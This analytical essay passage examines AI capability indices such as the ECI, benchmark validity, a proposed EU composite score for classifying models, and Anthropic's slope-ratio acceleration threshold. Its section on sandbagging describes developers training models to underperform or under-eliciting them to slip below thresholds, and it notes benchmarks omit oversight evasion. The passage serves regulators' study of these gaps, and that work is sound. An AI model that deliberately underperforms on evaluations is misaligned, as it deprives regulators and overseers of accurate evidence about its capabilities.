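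Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new, but the distances between models, which Zhu's price index depends on, changed a great deal. When Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the estimated fall in the price of a given level of capability shrank from 59% a year to 32%. Under the more cautious treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

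A rule that covers the five most capable models uses only the ranking, so removing a few bad benchmarks probably wouldn't change which models it covers. A rule that applies above a fixed score, or that responds to how fast scores are rising, also depends on the spacing between scores. An index builder's report that its rankings are robust is no evidence that either of these rules is robust.

Zhu could not establish whether the results would extend beyond these benchmarks, because different benchmarks cover different models and the overlap was too small to tell whether capability is one dimension or several.

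The capability estimates passed the extrapolation checks, correlating at 0.88 with release date, 0.70 with rankings based on human users' preferences, and 0.93 with the ECI. Zhu points out that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. The agreement with the ECI is especially weak evidence because both measures draw on Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores. In a stricter check, Zhu estimated ability from answers to individual questions in five benchmarks. The median correlation with the overall scale was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

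For the decision step, Zhu examined how precise the estimates were for different models. The typical error for the most capable fifth of models was less than half that for the least capable fifth. Zhu had expected the leading models to have the largest errors because they have saturated so many benchmarks, but companies and leaderboards also test them on more benchmarks. This is reassuring for a regulator that cares mainly about the frontier, but less so for a small developer whose model has only a handful of results and whose score could easily fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Precise estimates also don't establish that the score measures the right quality.

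### Agreement with users' ratings

Comparing the ECI with judgements that don't depend on benchmarks is a better check on whether it measures something real. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating for each model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared these ratings with the ECI for 53 models and found a correlation of 0.934 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962).

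This is good evidence that the ECI is not just an artefact of how people write benchmarks. But some of the agreement probably arises because both numbers go up with each generation of models. Votes also reflect which answer people like, which is rather far from what most regulators want to know. A model could write emails that people like and be useless to a terrorist, or the reverse.

### Tests against real work

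Performance on real work is a more demanding criterion, at least for decisions about benefits. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

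A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that had roughly tied at the top of the ECI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. So even the highest ECI score doesn't show that a model can do this work as well as the staff do. An employer that wants to know whether a model can replace a person would have to test that directly.

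These tasks come from one small research organisation, though, and a model's performance also depends on which work the testers choose. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but they call it bad at software engineering. The SemiAnalysis team left out government and real estate to focus on the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most. Because "real work" is not a single criterion either, an employer or a ministry would have to check the ECI against the work it has in mind.

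Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for them, and their writers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than match a human standard. Real tasks also require a model to gather context for itself.

Benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent and carries out a task over many steps come closest to real work, but they have their own sources of error. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that errors in the tasks, the simulated users and the grading compound. If these three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the losses are independent. As an example of the underlying failures, Caban cites a study in which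 agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

An average score can also hide how consistent a model is. A model's ceiling is what it can do at its best, its floor is what it can do every time, and which one matters depends on the decision. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time at some step in a cyberattack. An attacker who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has an 89% chance of at least one success, so a regulator worried about misuse should look at the ceiling. A hospital that needs ten correct answers in a row should look at the floor, because even a model that is right 97% of the time will manage that only 74% of the time. (Both figures assume the tries are independent.) A single index can't serve both purposes equally well, and a model that improves its floor but not its ceiling becomes more useful but not necessarily more dangerous.

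### Dangers that the benchmarks leave out

The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies relevant to systemic risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in six well-known benchmarks bear on each. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sort all 194,955 questions, after checking its judgement against human experts' on a sample of 597. Agreement was good, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

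| Item in the Code of Practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

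Even the large question counts overstate how well the capabilities are tested. Most of the questions under hallucination are ordinary exam questions, which are included because a wrong answer is a false statement. Handling images, sound and other media has the most questions, 9,502, but the great majority only describe a picture or diagram in words.

Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety. Some of those would have provided evidence about hacking or AI research, so the zeros apply only to six mostly exam-style benchmarks. The ECI, for instance, does include programming benchmarks. Even so, a large collection of questions does not necessarily cover the dangers a law addresses.

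If dangerous abilities depend on the same common factor as everything else, a high ECI is evidence of them even if no component tests them, just as a good result in physics suggests that a student could learn chemistry. This is plausible for hacking, which requires a lot of programming, but much less so for tendencies such as resisting oversight, which depend on how the developer trained the model as well as on how able it is. Prandi and colleagues also cite research in which general capability explained much of the difference between models on safety benchmarks, with more capable models looking safer. A rise in an index could therefore accompany both better behaviour on some tests and a greater ability to do harm. To find out how well the index predicts each danger, someone would have to test many models for it directly.

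### From many models to one

Suppose somebody did this and found that the ECI correlated with danger as strongly as it does with Arena ratings, at 0.934. That would be an excellent result by the standards of most social science, but a regulator could still badly misjudge a particular model.

Measure both quantities in standard deviations from the average. If they follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, a model that is $x$ above average on the index will on average be $rx$ above average in danger. Individual models scatter around that value with a standard deviation of

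$$\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

For $r=0.934$ this is 0.36, so more than a third of the original spread remains. Suppose also that one standard deviation is 10 ECI points, that models more than one standard deviation above average in danger count as dangerous, and that the regulator sets its threshold one standard deviation above average on the ECI. A model five points below the threshold then has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, or 18% if the correlation is only 0.70. In the earlier example, a regulator that considered a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should test any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, so it should test this one.

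The score is less reliable for comparing models that score close together. Under the same assumptions, the higher-scoring model is the more dangerous one 82% of the time when two models are five ECI points apart, but only 57% of the time when they are one point apart, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A correlation also shrinks when the models are more alike. The 53 models in the Arena comparison differ widely in ability. Among leading models whose scores vary only a quarter as much, a correlation of 0.934 would drop to about 0.55, even if the index and the danger worked the same way as before. Regulators face this problem near a threshold, where the hard cases are models with similar scores.

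The errors discussed so far are random, but others are predictable. Gringras and Salahshoor describe three kinds of model that the ECI may rank wrongly. Two are specialists: models trained mainly for coding, and models adapted for medicine, law or teaching. The third is older models, some of which may look weaker than they are because nobody retested them with comparable effort after reasoning modes became common. A small model trained heavily on virology would count as an adapted model. If such models are rare in the sample, they have almost no effect on the correlation, so the regulator cannot use it to tell whether the next model it assesses is one of them.

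Raising one model's score doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous, even though more capable models may tend to be more dangerous. A developer could improve its model's school mathematics and gain a few ECI points without making the model more useful to criminals. Another could remove material about pathogens from the training data and make its model safer without changing its ECI. A rule based on the ECI would penalise the first developer and give the second no credit.

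### Are the alternatives better?

The reply to these objections is that a regulator has to use some measure, and the alternatives may be worse. Gringras and Salahshoor make this case well. They needed a measure of model ability to find out how far the models that academics test lag behind the best available ones. Release dates were unsuitable because Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day but differ noticeably in ability. Many of the tasks in the academic papers had no matching benchmark. Expert rankings would have given the researchers too much freedom to steer the result. They therefore chose the ECI as the "least-bad option".

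Zhu's leaderboard study supports them. Release date and scale together explained 46% of the variation in the hidden economic benchmarks, while a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. According to Prandi and colleagues, the EU's usual criterion for systemic risk is the amount of compute used in training, a measure of scale. A capability index would very likely be a better guide than training compute to what a model can do.

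Kearns gives a more general reason for optimism: many flawed measurements can add up to a good one because their errors tend to cancel. This works for independent errors, but not for errors the benchmarks share. If none of them tests whether a model can evade oversight, adding twenty more like them won't measure that ability either.

Where direct tests for a danger exist, as they do for hacking, a regulator should prefer them to a general index. The index is more useful for dangers that nobody knows how to test for yet, where a rough guess from overall capability may be the best available.

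Gringras and Salahshoor took the median over 12,668 papers, so a score that was too high for one model mattered little if the scores for others were too low. They warn readers not to use their measure to predict what AI can do on the particular task in any one paper. A regulator deciding about one model has a harder job, because it can't average out errors across models.

A regulator could still copy one precaution from Gringras and Salahshoor, who repeated their main comparisons with other measures of capability. Most of their conclusions held, but some of the differences they had found changed in size. One comparison covered only papers whose authors had tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was already available. There was always a gap between the two models on the ECI, because Gringras and Salahshoor had chosen the pairs that way. On the Artificial Analysis index, the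 median gap was zero. A developer whose model crosses the threshold on one index but not on another could fairly ask the regulator to take a closer look.

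## Could a regulator classify AI models by a benchmark score?

The EU's AI Act already classifies some AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The Act also allows for benchmarks, and in 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a proposal to use a composite score. The proposal includes a formula and a table of test results, so anyone can work out how it would have classified particular models.

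### How the AI Act classifies models

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under *Article 51*, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should assess with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

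The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with one another and does not mention danger. But the recital also states that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and it calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A score could therefore fit the legal definition well without strongly predicting systemic risk, because there is little evidence that general capability tracks danger.

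The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Compute is a rough guide to capability, but a developer can estimate it in advance. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidance, developers may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. A benchmark score isn't available that early because there is no finished model to test.

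*EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a developer may rebut the presumption by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Orrick adds that the burden of proof lies with the developer. Crossing the compute threshold is therefore more than a signal, but it doesn't settle the classification. Staying below it doesn't guarantee an exemption either, because the Commission can still designate the model. The system can thus correct both false alarms and misses.

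Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces:

- the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a stand-in such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
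- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The Commission has to consider all seven criteria, but the annex doesn't weight them or set a pass mark. Benchmark results are therefore one input to an overall judgement.

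Classification brings substantial duties under Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Developers of open-source models lose an exemption from some documentation rules. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

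### The proposed formula

Three outside experts, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), proposed the composite score in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Their proposal is not the Commission's position. The score is meant to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones, and they leave open whether it is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

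They consider benchmarks potentially more robust than compute because a model's ability also depends on the quality of its training data. For their worked example, they ran 33 models on four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge with ten answer options per question, and GPQA-diamond consists of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval tests programming. Hobbhahn and colleagues standardised the results, ran a PCA and used the first component as the score. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

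$$S = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA-diamond} + 2.30\,\text{MATH-level-5} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25.$$

Subtracting 5.25 puts the average score of the 33 models at about zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient partly because models' scores on it vary less, so a one-point difference is larger relative to the spread. Adjusted for spread, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro.

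The PCA therefore makes little difference here. A plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above the example threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simplified version with near-equal weights for a regulator that wants something easy to explain. The regulator could also choose the weights itself in that version.

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave a threshold of 0.99. These are some of the results in their table:

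| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.3% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 15.2% | −1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 80.5% | −3.48 |

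Putting GPT-4o's results into the published formula gives

$$2.60(0.735)+3.27(0.439)+2.30(0.476)+1.98(0.902)-5.25 \approx 0.98.$$

The table has 0.993 because Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated it with unrounded coefficients. A developer who used the printed formula, with its rounded coefficients, would find that GPT-4o falls just short of a threshold based on GPT-4o. A regulator could easily fix this by publishing the coefficients to more decimal places.

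The choice of reference model matters far more than the weights. Using GPT-4o as the reference covers 9 of the 33 models, while using OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, would cover only two. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the enforcement authority, which would have to weigh legal, policy and risk considerations.

### Models close to the threshold

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.942, about 0.05 below GPT-4o. With GPQA-diamond's coefficient of 3.27, that gap is equivalent to 1.6 percentage points on the benchmark. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so three more correct answers would have put Mistral Large over the 0.99 threshold. With different questions of the same kind, its GPQA-diamond result would typically vary by about 3.5 points, more than twice the gap.

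Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise to the benchmark results to test how much their ranking would change. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and falls as more pairs of models swap places. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, tau was 0.966. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so about nine pairs had swapped places. They describe the method as "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", though they call these tests preliminary.

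The ranking is indeed stable, but a classification near the line can still be unstable. Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, and most pairs, such as o3-mini and Llama-2-7B, are in no danger of swapping. Classification depends only on which side of the threshold each model falls. If the noise on each benchmark is independent and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the composite score is

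$$\sigma\sqrt{2.60^2+3.27^2+2.30^2+1.98^2}\approx 5.16\,\sigma.$$

For $\sigma=0.025$ that is 0.13, about two and a half times the gap between the two models. If the weights and threshold stay fixed, Mistral Large would score above the threshold in about 35% of repeated tests, and GPT-4o would fall below it in about half. Hobbhahn and colleagues believe that noise this large is unrealistic, and they may be right. But even with noise of one percentage point per benchmark, Mistral Large would score above the threshold in about one test in six.

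They also recalculated the ranking without each benchmark in turn, and tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. But dropping HumanEval and keeping the other coefficients the same would put Mistral Large slightly ahead of GPT-4o. HumanEval could well be dropped in practice, because Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect it is already so easy that it doesn't distinguish between leading models.

The full proposal would add two benchmarks on which models work as agents, one in software engineering and one in machine-learning engineering. These would cover skills the other four barely test. But to save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using only 50 of the 500 software problems. The score of a model that solves about half of those would have a 95% margin of error of around 14 percentage points, so the broader coverage could come with more noise.

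In the example, only five of the 33 models score within 0.26 of the threshold, a margin twice the noise in the smallest robustness test. A regulator could examine those five individually and classify the other 28 by score, provided the tests had worked properly. That seems better than letting a difference of three exam questions decide a model's classification, but the regulator would need staff with the time and skill to examine the five.

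### DeepSeek-R1's failed test

The tests did not work properly for DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest openly available models in early 2025. It scored −2.66, far below much weaker models such as Llama-2-7B, while the same company's DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, comfortably above the threshold. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning, and it kept running out of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) before it could submit an answer.

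Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose this failure. They describe the table as a proof of concept with many known problems and say that a real system would have to be much more rigorous. The error still shows how easily a regulator could exempt one of the models it most wanted to catch, even if nobody tried to cheat.

R1's score of 7.1% on GPQA-diamond looks suspicious, because random guessing among four options would give about 25%. Other rows look suspicious too. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solved 80.5% of the programming problems but got less than 3% on each of the other benchmarks. Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, beat GPT-4o by 26 points on MATH-level-5 despite getting only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results by statistical estimation, so that result may be an estimate.

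A regulator could automatically check for results below chance, large numbers of unfinished answers and implausible differences between benchmarks. A person would then have to read the transcripts, because the composite score alone does not show whether a model was unable to answer or ran out of tokens before finishing.

These faulty rows also went into the PCA, so they affected the formula for every other model. They probably had little effect on the order of the models, since the average tau was still 0.993 when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed ten models at random. But they report no equivalent test of how many models changed class.

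### Cheaper tests first

Running every benchmark on every model would be wasteful, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt without further testing. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the thresholds are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass these stages take the remaining benchmarks and receive a composite score. The percentages are illustrative.

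In the example, the gates would save a lot of work. The first would exempt 19 of the 33 models. The second would exempt three more if failing either test is enough, or one more if a model has to fail both. The wording is unclear on this point. On either reading, the gates would not exempt any of the nine models at or above the final threshold.

DeepSeek-R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would exempt it at the first gate, so the regulator would never see its even stranger result on GPQA-diamond. Gates also suit specialised models poorly, because a high score on one benchmark cannot make up for a low score on another. A model that was excellent at software engineering but mediocre at exams would never reach the agent benchmarks.

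The gates also make cheating easier. Under the four-benchmark formula, o3-mini could score zero on MMLU-Pro and still have a composite score of about 1.05, above the threshold. With the gates, scoring 14.3 points lower on MMLU-Pro alone would exempt it. A regulator could keep most of the savings by spot-checking exempt models on another benchmark, especially those from developers known to build strong models.

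### Updates every six months

Because the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, any fixed threshold will go out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator review the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. The regulator would drop a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of the highest possible score.

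The report's example needed an update before it was published. It treats GPT-4o as the borderline model as of February 2025, but a note in the same report says that by July, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice. The formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, which a model would get with perfect results on all four benchmarks.

Raising the threshold could exempt a model from duties that had applied to it, even though the model had not changed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the set of covered models may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. Exempting an older model can make sense when defenders have used newer models to fix the software flaws it can find, because it is then less dangerous. It makes much less sense when the danger is help with biological weapons, because a better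 model elsewhere doesn't make a pathogen any less deadly.

Setting each new threshold would also be somewhat circular. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the threshold to separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest, so the regulator must already have decided which models are the most advanced. The score would then help the regulator apply the same standard to models it had not yet considered, but it would have made the original decision on other grounds.

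The legal timetable is another obstacle. The Commission can change the thresholds in Article 51 through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the two institutions three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If every update needed its own act, the wait alone could fill the six-month cycle. A workable system would need a quicker way to revise the technical details.

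### Safeguards against sandbagging

Developers have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, if a high score brings extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to do this. A developer could train its model to do worse on the benchmarks, or it could test a capable model with poor elicitation. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do.

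The main deterrent to both is reputation, because companies advertise their benchmark results and a low score could put off customers. This should work quite well for a company that competes to have the best model, particularly if its model is far above the threshold and would have to look much worse to fall below it. It should work less well near the threshold. Mistral Large missed it by a margin few customers would notice, and a company in GPT-4o's position could get under it by lowering its score by a similar amount.

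Hobbhahn and colleagues would also prohibit developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. They expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. The regulator could look for statistical evidence by comparing a model's results on public questions with its results on similar hidden ones, and they mention hidden test sets as an option. However, hidden questions make it harder for developers to assess their own models, which is why the proposal otherwise favours public benchmarks.

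To prevent poor elicitation, the proposal specifies how to run the question-and-answer tests. The model reasons step by step without worked examples, at a fixed randomness setting, and testers average three runs on three of the four benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore think under-elicitation is unlikely on these tests. DeepSeek-R1's failure on these same tests is strong evidence against this. The instructions set no minimum token budget, so a developer could follow them and still reproduce R1's failure on purpose.

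If the regulator got a substantially better result than the developer using the same methods, the regulator's result would take precedence. This helps guard against false reporting, but not against a flawed method. If the developer tested the model with too small a token budget, a regulator using the same budget would get the same misleading score. The regulator would also need the right to use better methods, and enough access and money to do so.

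### Measuring generality

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, deal with an earlier step in the law, which is whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Their study appeared in the same Joint Research Centre collection. They start with 14 cognitive abilities and reduce them to four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
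- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues' procedure rates how much each test question demands of an ability, makes comparisons with human performance, and combines the results from the four domains into one measure of generality. Hobbhahn and colleagues' score can be interpreted only relative to the models and benchmarks used to fit it, whereas a scale based on question demands should not shift whenever a stronger model comes out. Burden and colleagues designed their approach to last about two years.

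They run sensitivity tests that vary the type of average, the threshold and whether a model must pass each domain separately, but they do not recommend a particular average or threshold. They conclude that such choices should depend on the context and remain open to revision.

One possible average is the harmonic mean, which divides the number of results by the sum of their reciprocals and penalises low results even more than the geometric mean does. If a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.3 in the fourth, its arithmetic mean is 0.75, its geometric mean 0.68 and its harmonic mean 0.60. At a threshold of 0.65, the model would count as general-purpose under the arithmetic and geometric means but not under the harmonic mean. A rule that required at least 0.5 in every domain would exclude the model regardless of its average.

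A penalty for weak domains is reasonable when assessing generality, because the law refers to a wide range of tasks. But the same penalty can hide a single dangerous skill, so the EU would have good reason to use different rules for its two classifications, even if it based both on the same tests.

### What the EU has adopted

The EU has not adopted either score. The Joint Research Centre released the studies in October 2025 in a collection of six, and presented them as evidence to inform policy. The amending regulation of July 2026 left Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged and kept the Commission's power to add benchmarks by delegated act. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used that power. Training compute is still the only numerical threshold in Article 51.

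Technical standards have not filled the gap. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. The briefing points developers to the Code of Practice instead.

The Commission can still consider benchmark results when it designates a model, and a developer can present them to rebut the compute presumption. Results presented by a developer call for particular caution, because the developer wants a low score and may have chosen and run the tests itself. A standard formula would make it harder to pick only the benchmarks on which a model looks weak, but the regulator would also need to know whether the developer had run them properly.

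That capacity is in question even under the current system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify how much compute a developer used and what its evaluations found.

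## Can an AI company judge its own acceleration from one index?

The EU's rules classify a model by how capable it is, whereas one of Anthropic's own thresholds depends on how fast the company's models are improving and whether AI is the reason. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research further, and it wants to notice such a loop early. Since April 2026, it has used the slope of a composite score as part of its evidence.

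### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and its wording keeps changing. According to Anthropic's log of revisions, the March 2025 version had two thresholds for AI research. One was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the other was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling includes better algorithms as well as more computing power.

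Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was in force when the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release largely because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that a model crosses the threshold in that version if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress by automating research, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic's shorthand for the second test is compressing two years of progress into one.

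Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats it as the latest version as of early November and summarises its test as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from the time before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. (Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity.)

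Some of these changes make the threshold stricter and others make it looser. Doubling the fastest earlier rate is harder than doubling an average one. But the word "expect" lets Anthropic declare a crossing before the data show a doubling, and "plausibly" lowers the standard of proof for the cause. The same record of progress could therefore meet one version of the threshold but not another.

The consequences of crossing the threshold are also less automatic than they once were. Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to determine which fixed package of safeguards each model needed. Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the policy now puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, and Anthropic may conclude that its existing safeguards are enough.

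### How the slope ratio works

Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research ability with a set of automated tasks, because a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research much. Mythos Preview did too well for the tasks to rule this out. For example, it made one piece of code run 399 times faster, and Anthropic counts a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. In the model's system card, Anthropic also introduced a measure based on the ECI.

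The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, uses the same kind of IRT fit as the public index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' AECI scores against time. It takes each model's highest-scoring configuration and leaves out any model that did not advance the frontier, which leaves only a small number of points. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier points and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one:

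$$R=\frac{b_{\text{late}}}{b_{\text{early}}}.$$

A slope ratio of 2 means the models are improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. If the company had followed a mechanical rule with a cut-off at 2, its choice of breakpoint would have determined whether it declared a doubling.

An invented example shows how one new model can produce such a wide range. A company's best score has been rising by 12 points a year, and its newest model lands 6 points above that trend. For simplicity, the later line runs straight from the breakpoint to the newest model.

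| Breakpoint | Gain expected from the old trend | Actual gain | Rate per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months earlier | 2 | 8 | 48 | 4.0 |
| 6 months earlier | 6 | 12 | 24 | 2.0 |
| 9 months earlier | 9 | 15 | 20 | 1.7 |

In general, if the old slope is $b$, the jump is $J$ and the later period lasts $T$ years, the ratio is

$$R=1+\frac{J}{bT}.$$

The jump is the same 6 points in every row, but a shorter later period makes it look like a faster rate. The ratio also can't be used to tell a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace. If the next few models stay 6 points above the old line, the jump was a one-off, and if they move further above it, the pace has changed. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

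Anthropic checked the calculation in several ways. It refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the spread of results as error bars. These were quite large for Mythos Preview because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It then went back to each past release date and refitted the index using only the data available at the time. This tested whether every new model looks like a break in the trend on the day it comes out, in which case another apparent break would mean little. Anthropic concluded that the trend bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

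Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, and refitting on random subsets does not address it, because all the subsets come from the benchmarks that the company regularly tracks. If those benchmarks are weighted towards skills on which Anthropic has been concentrating, most of the subsets will be too, and the error bars won't show it. Anthropic admits that using these benchmarks has a selection effect. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they cannot reproduce the company's figures.

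### Other explanations for a bend

Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. If overall progress hasn't sped up, the company reasons, AI can't be speeding it up. If progress has sped up, Anthropic needs to investigate why, because its pace also depends on headcount, tools and compute, and the company is interested only in the part that comes from AI.

A steady slope in the index is good evidence that progress has not taken off, but weaker evidence that AI is contributing little. Suppose that new ideas get harder to find, so that progress without AI would have slowed by half, and that AI doubles it back to the old rate. The index would keep rising in a straight line even though research depended on AI for half its speed.

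A bend can also have causes other than AI doing research, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers an example. Epoch AI tested four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those up to six months ahead, before adding another data point and repeating the process. This is a stricter test than comparing slopes on either side of a chosen date, because each curve is scored only on data that was not used to fit it.

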